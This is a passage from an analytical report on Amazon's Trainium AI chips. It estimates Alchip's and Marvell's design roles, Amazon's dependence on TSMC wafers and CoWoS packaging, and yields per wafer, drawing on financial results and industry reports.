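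| Quarter | Alchip's revenue |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | About $319 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $297.4 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $223 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $152.7 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $132.4 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | A record, so above roughly $400 million |

Alchip's revenue fell from about $1.6 billion in 2024 to $992 million in 2025. Quartr reports that net income fell by only 11 percent, to $179.5 million. The lost revenue was mostly from low-margin sales of finished chips, which is consistent with losing a large turnkey customer.

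In May 2026, when the first-quarter results came out, Shen forecast that sales would pick up in the second quarter and grow very strongly from the third because of North American demand for a 3-nanometer AI accelerator, according to SemiWiki's *Net Income Up YoY Despite Revenue Decline* (2026). North American customers had accounted for only 23 percent of first-quarter revenue, or about $30 million, so a jump in total revenue would be easy to trace to that demand.

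The jump in Alchip's sales came on schedule. *AI ASIC放量！「這大廠」拿下北美CSP大單 目標價上看6850元* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網, reports that the company's revenue and profit both set records in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue must therefore have exceeded the $404.1 million of the last quarter of 2024, allowing for changes in the exchange rate, which means that sales at least tripled in two quarters. If customers outside North America kept buying at the first quarter's rate, North American sales reached about $300 million, ten times their earlier level.

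Alchip's profit grew more slowly than its revenue. Earnings per share were 37.68 New Taiwan dollars, slightly more than twice the 18.3 of the last quarter of 2025, while revenue was at least 2.6 times as high. The lower profit margin fits a return to selling finished chips and supports the report that Alchip buys the components for some Trainium3 chips in its own name.

This evidence makes it very likely that Alchip supplies a large 3-nanometer accelerator to a North American cloud company. Identifying that chip as Trainium3 relies on Patel and colleagues, the Taipei Times and the timing. Amazon put Trainium3 on general sale in December 2025, about half a year before Alchip's production sales took off. The dates could still fit, because the chip was then running in only a few data centers, and the early chips may have been made with Annapurna's own masks, which account for most of the volume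 and add little to Alchip's sales.

Shen also raised the 2027 growth forecast to more than 100 percent, citing secured capacity and a larger share of the customer's orders. If Alchip's share can grow, someone else must hold the rest. That could be Marvell or, just as easily, Annapurna, which buys directly for its own version of Trainium3 and might shift some of that volume to Alchip. So we can't tell from Shen's remark whether Marvell kept a share.

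Marvell's accounts are much less useful for Trainium3. If Marvell had lost its biggest custom chip, its custom revenue should fall once sales of the old chip end, and it has not visibly fallen. But Marvell's forecast of at least 20 percent growth in fiscal 2027 amounts to only about $300 million for the year, while Alchip added nearly that much to its quarterly revenue between the first and third quarters of 2026. Marvell's forecast increase is modest for the main supplier of a fast-growing new accelerator, which counts somewhat against Marvell having that role. However, the forecast was a minimum, and Marvell has since become more optimistic.

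In August 2026 Murphy predicted "a significant acceleration in our Custom business" from the second half of the fiscal year, in a statement quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell CEO pins custom silicon acceleration to second half of fiscal 2027* (2026). At the same time, Marvell raised its forecast for total revenue to about $12 billion for fiscal 2027 and $18 billion for fiscal 2028, according to Hsiao's *Marvell raises its outlook twice in two quarters* (2026). On December 1 it forecast revenue of $3.9 billion, plus or minus 5 percent, for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to trend's *Marvell stellt dank KI-Boom starken Umsatz in Aussicht* (2026). That would be 23 percent more than the previous quarter's revenue and 76 percent more than the $2.219 billion that Marvell (2026) reported for the same quarter a year earlier.

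These totals include networking and optical parts, which Marvell sells to nearly every large cloud company. Even the growth in custom chips could plausibly come from Google rather than Amazon. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell Technology Q2 2027* (2026) reports that Marvell expanded a custom-chip deal with Google and granted Google a warrant for up to 7 percent of Marvell's shares, tied to revenue milestones. A warrant of that size makes sense only if Marvell expects very large orders.

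Google is also probably the new custom-chip customer that Marvell has mentioned but not named. This is uncertain, because an expanded deal implies that Google was already a customer. Either way, Marvell's custom-chip revenue can now rise steeply without any contribution from Trainium, so it is poor evidence of Marvell's role in generations after Trainium2. It was better evidence for Trainium2 because Marvell had fewer large accelerator programs then.

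### Trainium4

Trainium4, the next generation, may come in two versions. Patel and colleagues reported in December 2025 that it was being developed on two tracks, which connect the accelerators differently. One uses UALink, an open standard backed by Amazon and several of Nvidia's other customers and rivals, at 224 gigabits per second per lane. The other uses NVLink Fusion. Patel and colleagues expect several design firms to take part, with Alchip leading the back-end work on both tracks.

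Amazon is probably running both tracks to avoid depending on one supplier. UALink lets Amazon buy switches from any company that follows the standard. NVLink ties Amazon more closely to Nvidia but is further along technically. Its newest links send 200 gigabits per second in each direction at once over the same wire, while ordinary links need separate wires for each direction. Running both tracks takes extra engineering, which gives Alchip more work whichever one Amazon ends up favoring.

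The NVLink version is more likely to be delayed. It needs an extra chiplet to connect Amazon's silicon to Nvidia's links, and Amazon has to test the two together. Patel and colleagues also expected Nvidia's specialists in this kind of circuit to prioritize Nvidia's own next system. If only one version is ready when Amazon puts its first Trainium4 servers into production, planned for the second half of 2027, it is more likely to be the UALink version. Amazon has nevertheless emphasized NVLink Fusion in its public statements.

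This chiplet revives an idea from Marvell's losing design for Trainium3, which also put the links on separate silicon. Amazon could then use one compute die for both tracks and change only the chiplet beside it. Whether Amazon has done this is unknown, but it would be much cheaper than laying out two large dies.

Alchip is developing a chip that fits. In May 2026 Shen said that Alchip expected strong engineering revenue from the tape-out of a 2-nanometer accelerator by the end of the year, SemiWiki reports. In October Taiwanese analysts forecast that a "fourth-generation" 2-nanometer chip for Alchip's large North American customer would enter mass production in 2027, according to 三立新聞網's *台股遭無差別攻擊跌千點！這檔「IC設計」法人喊買進今跌停 入場時間曝* (2026). They call the customer's current chip the third generation.

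They call the current chip the third and the next one the fourth, which matches Amazon's own numbering. A count of only the chips Alchip worked on would be one lower, because Alchip missed one of this customer's generations. Together with the production date, the numbering makes it probable that the 2-nanometer accelerator is Trainium4. This is still an inference, because Amazon has not said which node Trainium4 uses and Alchip has not said whose chip it is.

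If it is correct, the schedule is tight, because a tape-out at the end of December 2026 would leave six to twelve months before the first servers are due. The factory needs several of those months to produce the first chips, and packaging, bring-up and server testing have to fit into the rest. This is feasible if the first version of the chip works, but a fault that required new masks would probably push Trainium4 into 2028.

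Alchip has already had one delay, though perhaps not on this chip. BriefGlance attributes the fall in first-quarter revenue to a postponed tape-out milestone. Designs on 3- and 2-nanometer nodes provided 21 percent of that quarter's revenue, or about $28 million, close to the $30 million from North America. The two amounts may be largely the same money from one customer, or the similarity may be a coincidence. Alchip's monthly sales may not show when the tape-out happens, because shipments of the 3-nanometer chip are now large enough to hide an engineering payment.

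Marvell could still help design Trainium4. Nvidia named both Marvell and Alchip among the first partners when it launched NVLink Fusion in May 2025, and Patel and colleagues expect other design firms to be involved but do not name them. Marvell is more likely to supply parts for the equipment around the chip. Patel and colleagues expect Trainium4 systems to extend NVLink from rack to rack over active electrical cables, linking more than 144 chips. Marvell's agreement with AWS lists signal processors for such cables, so Marvell could earn money from every large Trainium4 system even if it designed no part of the accelerator.

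## Wafers: Amazon's dependence on TSMC

TSMC has had no visible competition to manufacture Trainium, although Alchip and Marvell have competed to lay it out. At this stage TSMC sells processed wafers. A foundry normally charges by the wafer, whether or not the dies on it work, so the buyer pays for the dies that fail. For Trainium3, the buyer is Annapurna for the Mariana chips and Alchip for the Anita chips. Alchip presumably includes the expected failures in its price.

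Amazon gave only the process node when it announced Trainium3 in December 2024, so TrendForce's *Amazon’s Next-gen AI Training Chip Trainium3 to Debut by 2025* (2024) relied on a Taiwanese newspaper to identify TSMC as the manufacturer. Amazon's executives are now more open. Annapurna's cofounder Nafea Bshara disclosed in 三立新聞網's *獨家／「沒魏哲家活不下去」三立財經台專訪AWS副總 揭台積電合作內幕* (2026) that TSMC had been an important early investor in Annapurna. Asked whether the current shortage might push Amazon to another supplier, he said TSMC was still the default choice. His answer reveals little about Amazon's private plans, because Amazon needs TSMC's wafers and he had every reason to be polite about the company in a Taiwanese interview.

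The technical obstacles to leaving TSMC are better evidence of Amazon's dependence. Trainium3's layout uses TSMC's standard cells, a SerDes built for N3P and a package that depends on TSMC's own CoWoS-R method. To use another foundry, Amazon would have to repeat nearly all of the back-end design, license new versions of the interface blocks and find another way to join the memory to the compute die. Amazon could afford this: if the switch cost $300 million (an invented figure) and Amazon made two million chips, it would add $150 to the cost of each. The delay is a bigger problem. If a new leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, as Bshara has said, one started at another foundry in December 2026 would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. Amazon expects to be well into the Trainium4 generation by then.

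### From N5 to N3P

Unlike Trainium2's N5, N3P was new when Amazon adopted it. It refines N3E, an earlier 3-nanometer process, and keeps the same design rules, so designers can reuse blocks they already have. Patel and colleagues say N3P runs about 5 percent faster than N3E at the same leakage, or uses 5 to 10 percent less power at the same speed. It also fits about 4 percent more circuitry in a given area.

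Most of the improvement over Trainium2's silicon therefore comes from the larger step from the 5-nanometer family to the 3-nanometer family. That step made logic much denser but barely shrank on-chip memory cells, so an accelerator with large on-chip memories gains less from it than a processor made mostly of logic.

The 3-nanometer family also lets designers mix stronger and weaker transistors within one block, trading speed against area and leakage. For N3P, TSMC improved the thin films that line the copper wires, which lowers the resistance of the wires and the vertical links between layers. The lower resistance suits Trainium3's long connections and allows a faster clock or a lower supply voltage.

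The leakage problem reduces these gains. Suppose leakage accounts for 20 percent of an accelerator's power and turns out 30 percent higher than planned (both figures are invented). The chip then uses 6 percent more power, enough to cancel the lower end of N3P's saving. Patel and colleagues share their assessment of the actual effect only with subscribers to their paid model, so others can't easily judge how serious it was.

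They trace the manufacturing difficulty to the fine wiring, where vertical links can be misshapen, etching can stop too early and the insulation can be damaged. A foundry reduces such defects by processing many wafers and tracing failures back to particular steps. Early customers pay for much of that learning, and Trainium3 was among the first large chips on N3P, along with Nvidia's Vera Rubin and one of the dies in AMD's MI450X. The report of slow progress is a year old. Defects have probably fallen since then, but neither Amazon nor TSMC has said by how much.

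### Trainium4's node

Amazon has not yet named a process node for Trainium4. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) gives the company's latest performance and memory targets but no node. Bshara told 三立新聞網 that N2P, an improved version of TSMC's 2-nanometer process, had done better than expected. Amazon would find that hard to judge without a design or at least a test chip on N2P, so it is probably planning some chip on that process. That chip may not be Trainium4, because Annapurna designs other chips too. But Alchip's 2-nanometer accelerator for a large North American customer also suggests that Trainium4 will use a 2-nanometer process, which is now the best guess.

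A new node alone can't come close to a tenfold gain in performance, so Amazon must be counting on more silicon in each package, less precise number formats, or both. Patel and colleagues expect the number of memory stacks to double, which would also require more die edge to connect them. Each Trainium4 may therefore use considerably more wafer area than a Trainium3, and Amazon would then need more wafers from TSMC to make the same number of chips.

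### From wafer to chip

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter d when each die has area S:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and an assumed die of 800 square millimeters, the terms are 88.4 and 23.6, which leaves 64 whole dies. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the simple yield formula gives a yield of 45 percent, so 29 dies work, enough for 14 Trainium3 chips.

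Amazon has not published the die's area, and 800 square millimeters may be too high. Patel and colleagues describe the wiring layer in each half of the package as "reticle-scale," meaning about as large as the 858 square millimeters a factory can print in one exposure. That layer has to carry the compute die and two memory stacks of a little over 100 square millimeters each, which would leave about 600 for the die. This estimate is rough because "reticle-scale" is a loose term.

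Spare circuits raise the usable share. Suppose the design can work around one defect in 70 percent of the die, where circuits repeat, while the other 30 percent has to be perfect. A die is then usable if it has no defects, or exactly one in the repairable part:

usable share = e^(−S×D) × (1 + 0.7×S×D)

Here D is the defect density. For the 800-square-millimeter die at 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the spares raise the share of usable dies from 45 to 70 percent. Amazon hasn't disclosed how much of Trainium3 is repairable, so the last column of the table is only an illustration.

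| Die area | Defects per cm² | Whole dies per wafer | Two-die chips, no spares | Two-die chips, with spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mm² | 0.10 | 64 | 14 | 22 |
| 800 mm² | 0.05 | 64 | 21 | 27 |
| 600 mm² | 0.10 | 90 | 24 | 35 |
| 600 mm² | 0.05 | 90 | 33 | 40 |

The results differ by nearly a factor of three, before any losses in packaging. An estimate of Trainium output based on a rumored wafer order could fall anywhere in that range. The table also suggests that N3P's slow progress hurts Amazon less than the simple formula implies. For the larger die, halving the defect rate yields 50 percent more chips without spares but only 23 percent more with them.

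The wafer price has little effect on the cost of a Trainium3 chip. At an assumed $20,000 per wafer, the chip's compute silicon costs between $500 and about $1,430. SemiAnalysis puts the upfront cost of the whole chip at $20,000 to $25,000, according to TechSpot. A 10 percent increase in the wafer price would add less than $150 per chip. Amazon could easily pay that much more to get more wafers.

### Competition for 3-nanometer wafers

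Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's chips and AI models, told Bloomberg in November 2026 that the main challenge would be securing enough supply from TSMC, according to TechSpot. Amazon is about to sell its chips to outsiders, so it has a reason to emphasize scarce supply over weak demand, and the claim needs independent evidence. It is also unclear from the remark whether wafers or TSMC's packaging limits supply more.

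TSMC supplies some of that support. At a ceremony in Arizona on December 4, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers that he had no more chips to offer them and jokingly blamed toolmakers for delivering too few machines (東森美洲電視, *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠*, 2026). TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, had already told investors in October that equipment was in tight supply, according to a transcript of the earnings call (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

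The 3-nanometer family brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other node. TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target. Wei said on the call that it was making an exception for 3 nanometers and gave dates for the new plants.

| New 3-nanometer plant | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
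| Arizona, second plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, an additional plant | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | 2028 |

None of these will add much to Trainium supply before late 2027, because a new plant takes several quarters to reach full output and each wafer takes months to make. TSMC is already adding some capacity sooner by converting 5-nanometer equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometer work. That leaves less capacity for Trainium2, so Amazon can't count on getting more of the older chip to make up the shortfall.

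Amazon competes for these wafers with Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Google, among others, according to Faisal's *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips* (2026). Broadcom also wants more, as EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports. Weaker phone sales could eventually free some capacity, and Wei mentioned pressure on consumer markets, but TSMC's smartphone revenue still rose 10 percent from the second quarter to the third.

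Morgan Stanley now expects 2 million Trainium3 chips in 2027, down from the 2.38 million it forecast in August. The source for the bank's note is Faisal's second-hand account on a small news site. The account attributes the cut partly to 3-nanometer capacity, but also to components and data-center infrastructure, so wafers are probably not the only limit.

Morgan Stanley expects total production of the chips to rise from 1.7 million in 2026 to 2 million in 2027, and the number Alchip helps produce to rise from 330,000 to 670,000. The rest would fall slightly, from 1.37 million to 1.33 million. If the forecast is right, and if the Alchip figures count only chips that Alchip supplies, all of the growth comes through Alchip. That would fit the guess that Amazon keeps the Anita version partly to get wafers TSMC has set aside for Alchip.

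With an 800-square-millimeter die and the higher defect rate, each wafer yields 14 to 22 chips, so 2 million chips would need roughly 8,000 to 12,000 wafers a month. Handel Jones, head of the research firm International Business Strategies, estimates that TSMC makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan. His estimate appears in a New York Times report retold in 三立新聞網's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026). On these figures, Trainium3 would take 3 to 5 percent of that output. TSMC could physically make many more wafers for Trainium3, but only by making fewer for other customers.

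How TSMC divides its wafers among customers is therefore crucial to Amazon, and TSMC seems to consider more than price. Wei said that TSMC sends its own teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centers, to see whether customers can use the chips they ask for. Amazon's data center construction may therefore strengthen its case for more wafers. A long record of large orders for other chips presumably helps too.

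TSMC doesn't publish what individual customers pay. *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (三立新聞網, 2026) reports that Wei told investors prices depend on the technology and on where TSMC makes the wafer. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4 percent in the third quarter, so it cost TSMC about $34 to make what it sold for $100. On the October call, TSMC asserted its bargaining power more openly than before, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026).

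Amazon has not said whether it has paid in advance to reserve capacity. TSMC hardly needs the money, since it held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. A prepayment would matter more to TSMC as a guarantee that Amazon will take the wafers it orders.

### Other factories

TSMC's plants in Arizona are the easiest alternative, because Amazon could keep most of its existing design. The first plant has produced chips in volume since late 2024 on N4, a refinement of N5, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The plant can make large accelerators. *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers* (Marquez, 2025) reported that Nvidia's wafers were in production there in October 2025. Bshara listed Arizona production as part of Amazon's work with TSMC, but N4 is the only process running there,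 so the chip made there cannot be Trainium3.

TSMC's second Arizona plant could make Trainium3 once it opens in the third quarter of 2027. Amazon would first have to show that chips made there meet the same specifications, so useful quantities would probably not arrive before 2028. They could still be worth having then, because Morgan Stanley now forecasts no Trainium4 chips before 2028.

Trainium4 production would be harder to move to the United States if the chip uses a 2-nanometer process, because TSMC lists 2-nanometer production at its third Arizona plant only by the end of the decade. TSMC has committed a total of $265 billion to the United States. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that the latest increase will pay for at least four more 2-nanometer plants. TSMC is also studying a site in Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab,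 Elon Musk's planned chip plant. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared factory. On those terms, Terafab would add capacity but would not give Amazon a second supplier.

Intel has made some progress in making chips for other companies. The Wall Street Journal reported a preliminary agreement for Intel to make some of Apple's chips, but experts quoted by the Taipei Times expected TSMC to remain Apple's main manufacturer. Amazon would need packaging as well as wafers for an accelerator. *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts* (Chang, 2026) reports yield problems with EMIB-T, Intel's method for joining large dies to memory. Apple's phone and laptop chips are much smaller than a Trainium die and are less affected by defects, so even a successful Apple order would not show that Intel could make Trainium economically.

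Samsung also makes advanced chips for other companies and, unlike TSMC, produces HBM itself. Amazon has not announced a Trainium design with either Samsung or Intel. Unless Amazon has secretly started one, neither firm is likely to deliver Trainium chips before mid-2028. The largest cloud companies are still moving toward TSMC's newest processes. Chang reports that Microsoft is adopting 2 nanometers early for its Maia 300 accelerator, so it would compete with Amazon for the wafers Trainium4 needs.

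### If production in Taiwan stopped

A blockade, a war or a severe earthquake could cut off new Trainium chips almost completely. Amazon's installed chips would keep running, so its cloud would grow more slowly before it lost any existing capacity. At the rate Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2027, a six-month stoppage would deprive Amazon of about a million chips. TSMC reported 82 days of inventory in the third quarter. If Trainium wafers spend about that long in its plants, about 450,000 of those chips would be stuck there unfinished.

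If production at TSMC were disrupted, buying from Nvidia would not help Amazon much. Trainium makes Amazon less dependent on Nvidia's chip designs, but both companies rely on TSMC, so the same disruption would stop most of Nvidia's supply. Every other large buyer would also be looking for replacements.

TSMC's Arizona plants currently offer little protection against a blockade of Taiwan. Jones estimates that they make about 30,000 wafers a month, or 10 to 12 percent of TSMC's supply of advanced wafers, on a process roughly two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. In the Times report retold by 三立新聞網, Jones argues that the plants help but don't greatly change the situation. Chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and is also working with outside firms, but until that capacity opens, a blockade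 would cut off the usual way of turning Arizona's wafers into finished accelerators.

The 3-nanometer plants in Arizona and Japan should reduce the risk for Trainium3 by 2028. A 2-nanometer Trainium4 would undo much of that, because Amazon's newest chip would again depend on a process that TSMC runs almost entirely in Taiwan. Taiwanese rules also require TSMC's overseas plants to stay at least one generation behind its plants in Taiwan.

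In an emergency, Amazon might do better with an older design. N4 is close enough to N5 that Amazon could probably adapt Trainium2 for the first Arizona plant. It would need new masks, time to qualify the chip, and packaging outside Taiwan. It would also have to share those 30,000 wafers a month with TSMC's other customers.

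## Packaging: the CoWoS stage

For every Trainium chip, Amazon needs separate allocations from TSMC for 3-nanometer wafers and for CoWoS packaging. CoWoS joins the compute dies to their memory and has its own plants, machines and waiting customers. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production, concludes that packaging and memory probably limited the supply of AI chips in 2024 and 2025 more than advanced wafers did.

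### How the parts are joined

HBM needs special packaging because it uses so many wires. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* compares an ordinary memory module, which sends data over 64 lines, with a stack of HBM4, which has 2,048. Each line runs at a similar speed, so the stack moves more data mainly because it has more lines. Even the 1,024 lines of each Trainium3 stack are too many for a circuit board, so HBM stacks sit less than a tenth of a millimeter from the compute die, and a thin layer of much finer wiring beneath both connects them.

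CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate," which is also the order of the work:

1. TSMC makes the wiring layers, dozens at a time, on a 300-millimeter wafer.
2. Machines place tested compute dies and HBM stacks on each wiring layer. Solder bumps a few tens of micrometers apart connect them to the wires below.
3. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, adds larger bumps to the underside and saws the wafer into separate assemblies.
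4. Each assembly goes onto a substrate, a small and dense circuit board that spreads the connections out until they are far enough apart for an ordinary board.

The industry measures packaging capacity in these wafers of wiring layers, so a "CoWoS wafer" is different from the 3-nanometer wafer that the compute dies come from.

TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS. In CoWoS-S, the wiring layer is a single piece of silicon. TSMC can print very fine wires on it with chipmaking tools and build capacitors into it, but large pieces of silicon are expensive and brittle. TSMC's *CoWoS®* page recommends the other two versions for wiring layers larger than 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimeters (a reticle is the largest area a chipmaking tool can print in one exposure).

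CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with a film of polymer and copper, which is cheaper and more flexible but has coarser wires. CoWoS-L also uses an organic layer, with small silicon bridges embedded where neighboring dies meet and the finest wiring is needed. Nvidia adopted CoWoS-L for its Blackwell chips.

| Version | Wiring layer | Wiring density | Size | Price per wafer (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
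| CoWoS-S | Silicon | Highest | Up to 3.3 reticles | $12,000 |
| CoWoS-R | Organic film | Lowest | Can exceed 3.3 reticles | – |
| CoWoS-L | Organic film with silicon bridges | High at the bridges, lower elsewhere | Can exceed 3.3 reticles | $17,000 |

The largest packages are quickly getting bigger. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages in volume. TSMC plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks.

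### Trainium's package

Trainium's two assemblies are small by comparison, each with one compute die and two HBM stacks on a wiring layer of about one reticle. Sources disagree about which version of CoWoS they use. Epoch AI lists Trainium under CoWoS-S. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) wrote "CoWoS-S / R" for Trainium2 in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*. A year later, Patel and colleagues described CoWoS-R for both generations and specified six copper layers in the film. The later account is more specific and is probably right, though Amazon has not confirmed it. Alchip's *Highlights 2nm ecosystem readiness, 3DIC integration, and advanced packaging leadership* doesn't settle the matter, because Alchip had designs using both versions in production by April 2026.

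Delivering power at a steady voltage requires charge stored close to the circuits. The silicon in CoWoS-S can contain capacitors to store it, but Trainium's organic film cannot, so it needs thousands of passive components. These are tiny silicon parts, mostly placed under the electrically noisiest areas, such as the memory interfaces. Patel and colleagues say the parts also allow denser wiring than the film alone would.

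The twenty-layer substrate sits below the film and uses an insulating material called ABF. The substrate also carries data between the two halves of the chip. Its bumps are 130 to 150 micrometers apart, several times the spacing on the film. The Trainium2 package also includes two blank pieces of silicon that only support the structure.

Amazon could have used a single wiring layer for both compute dies and all four stacks. It would have covered about 1,700 square millimeters, well within the limit for CoWoS-S. Amazon most likely split the layer to reduce cost. Patel and colleagues say the organic film is much cheaper than silicon, and it also flexes slightly when the parts around it expand at different rates.

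Small assemblies also waste less of each wafer. By the usual approximation for dies per wafer, each wafer holds 59 assemblies of 858 square millimeters, enough for 29 chips at two assemblies each. It would hold only 25 wiring layers of twice that size. Splitting the package therefore gives Amazon about a sixth more chips from each CoWoS wafer, which is valuable when TSMC is short of those wafers.

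In return, Amazon accepts a slower connection between the two halves. Far fewer wires fit along the edge of a die in the substrate than in the film. In their 2024 article, Patel and colleagues mention a slight penalty when a compute die reads memory attached to the other die. Programmers can avoid much of it by keeping data in the half that uses it. Anthropic, which accounts for most of the demand for Trainium2, writes its own low-level code for the chip, so it can do this. Some of the outside customers Amazon hopes to win from late 2027 will probably be less willing to make the effort.

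Trainium4 may need more wiring than CoWoS-R can easily fit. Trainium3's four memory stacks have 4,096 data lines, while eight stacks of HBM4 would have 16,384. If Amazon kept two compute dies, each would need four times as many memory wires. Patel and colleagues warn that purely organic layers run out of space at the edge of the die as designers add fast connections. Amazon could add compute dies, rely more heavily on the small silicon parts, or move to CoWoS-L, where it would compete more directly with Nvidia for capacity.

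### What a bad joint costs

Suppose a compute die costs $500, its two memory stacks together cost $1,100 and packaging adds $200. A packaging failure would then waste all $1,800. The die and memory prices are invented, and the packaging price is roughly the CoWoS-S wafer price divided by 59.

TSMC can limit the loss by testing each assembly before mounting the pair on the substrate. Let a be the share of assemblies that work and m the share of mountings that succeed. The number of assemblies used for each good chip is then:

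- tested before mounting: 2 / (a × m)
- tested only at the end: 2 / (a² × m)

The assembly yield is squared because, without the early test, a good assembly is lost whenever it is paired with a bad one. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of CoWoS-S packages work. The table uses two values from that range and an invented yield of 99 percent for mounting.

| Assemblies that work | Testing | Assemblies used per good chip | Parts wasted per good chip |
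|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Before mounting | 2.06 | $111 |
| 98% | Only at the end | 2.10 | $186 |
| 95% | Before mounting | 2.13 | $228 |
| 95% | Only at the end | 2.24 | $429 |

With a single large wiring layer, one bad joint would ruin both dies and all four stacks, so the result would be about as bad as in the cases with late testing. The split package therefore saves Amazon money on failures as well as materials.

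The lost memory may matter more than the lost money, because Amazon might not be able to buy replacements in time. On a run of two million chips, a drop in yield from 98 to 95 percent would use up another 130,000 assemblies, even with early testing. Those assemblies would contain enough memory for 65,000 chips.

TSMC's actual yields are probably near the top of the range. According to TrendForce, Jun He, who runs TSMC's advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that yields on 5.5-reticle packages were consistently above 98 percent. Trainium's much smaller assemblies should have similar yields, although an organic film can fail in different ways and He gave no separate figure for CoWoS-R.

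### From shortage to expansion

Alchip's revenue fell 7 percent between the second and third quarters of 2023, and the company blamed a shortage of CoWoS packaging. Finance chief Daniel Wang called CoWoS supply a deciding factor in Alchip's revenue, according to the Taipei Times, which named Amazon as one of Alchip's AI customers. Demand was strong at the time, and Shen said that the largest customer's forecast for 2024 was far above its 2023 figure.

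Later events support Alchip's explanation that supply problems caused its bad quarter. Shen expected production to run more smoothly from the middle of the fourth quarter. In 2024, TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS capacity and Alchip's revenue reached about $1.6 billion. Alchip did not say whose chips were late in 2023, so the effect on Amazon is uncertain.

TSMC doesn't publish its monthly CoWoS capacity, and outside estimates differ. TrendForce cites industry estimates that TSMC would expand from 75,000–80,000 wafers a month to as many as 120,000–130,000 by the end of 2026. *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, reports at least 200,000 a month for 2027.

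| Date | Estimated CoWoS wafers per month at TSMC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026, lower forecast | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026, higher forecast | 120,000–130,000 | TrendForce |
| 2027, forecast | At least 200,000 | DIGITIMES |

TSMC told the Taipei Times and others in May 2026 that capacity would grow by an average of 90 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. As a rough check, applying that rate to the 2023 estimate gives 169,000 to 209,000 wafers a month in 2027, so the report of 200,000 is plausible. The same calculation gives 89,000 to 110,000 for 2026, almost exactly Epoch AI's range. This only weakly supports the lower forecast, because TSMC may not be growing at an even pace.

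Forecasters have repeatedly had to raise their estimates of CoWoS capacity. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. By March 2026, Zeng (2026) of the market-research firm IDC put TSMC's target at 125,000.

The shortage has also eased at times. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity around the start of 2025, then between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of the year. *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom* (Chen and Chen) described reports of even more idle capacity that summer. Both can be consistent with a shortage of one type of CoWoS, since Epoch AI notes that CoWoS-L remained tight while CoWoS-S had slack.

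For the same reason, total capacity is an imperfect guide to Trainium's supply. TSMC has concentrated its expansion on CoWoS-L and increased CoWoS-S output by reassigning equipment, according to TrendForce. CoWoS-R shares many of the later steps with both but needs different equipment for the wiring layer, so TSMC could have spare capacity for one version and not for another.

In August 2026 Jun He said of customer demand, "We haven’t fully met demand yet, but we’re getting very close." Amazon seems less satisfied. DIGITIMES's *CoWoS吃緊不找三星英特爾？* (2026) reported on December 4 that a senior AWS chip executive wanted TSMC and other Taiwanese suppliers to expand faster. Customers always want more capacity, and Amazon loses nothing by asking, but the request suggests that packaging is part of the supply problem DeSantis described in November.

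### Who gets the capacity

Nvidia takes most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI estimates its share at 53 percent in 2024 and 58.5 percent in 2025. For 2026, Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers, ahead of Broadcom and AMD, according to a DIGITIMES report cited by Zuhair in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. The report puts this at more than half of TSMC's capacity. The share may be closer to two-thirds, because even if capacity rose steadily to 125,000 wafers a month, it would total only about 1.2 million wafers over the year.

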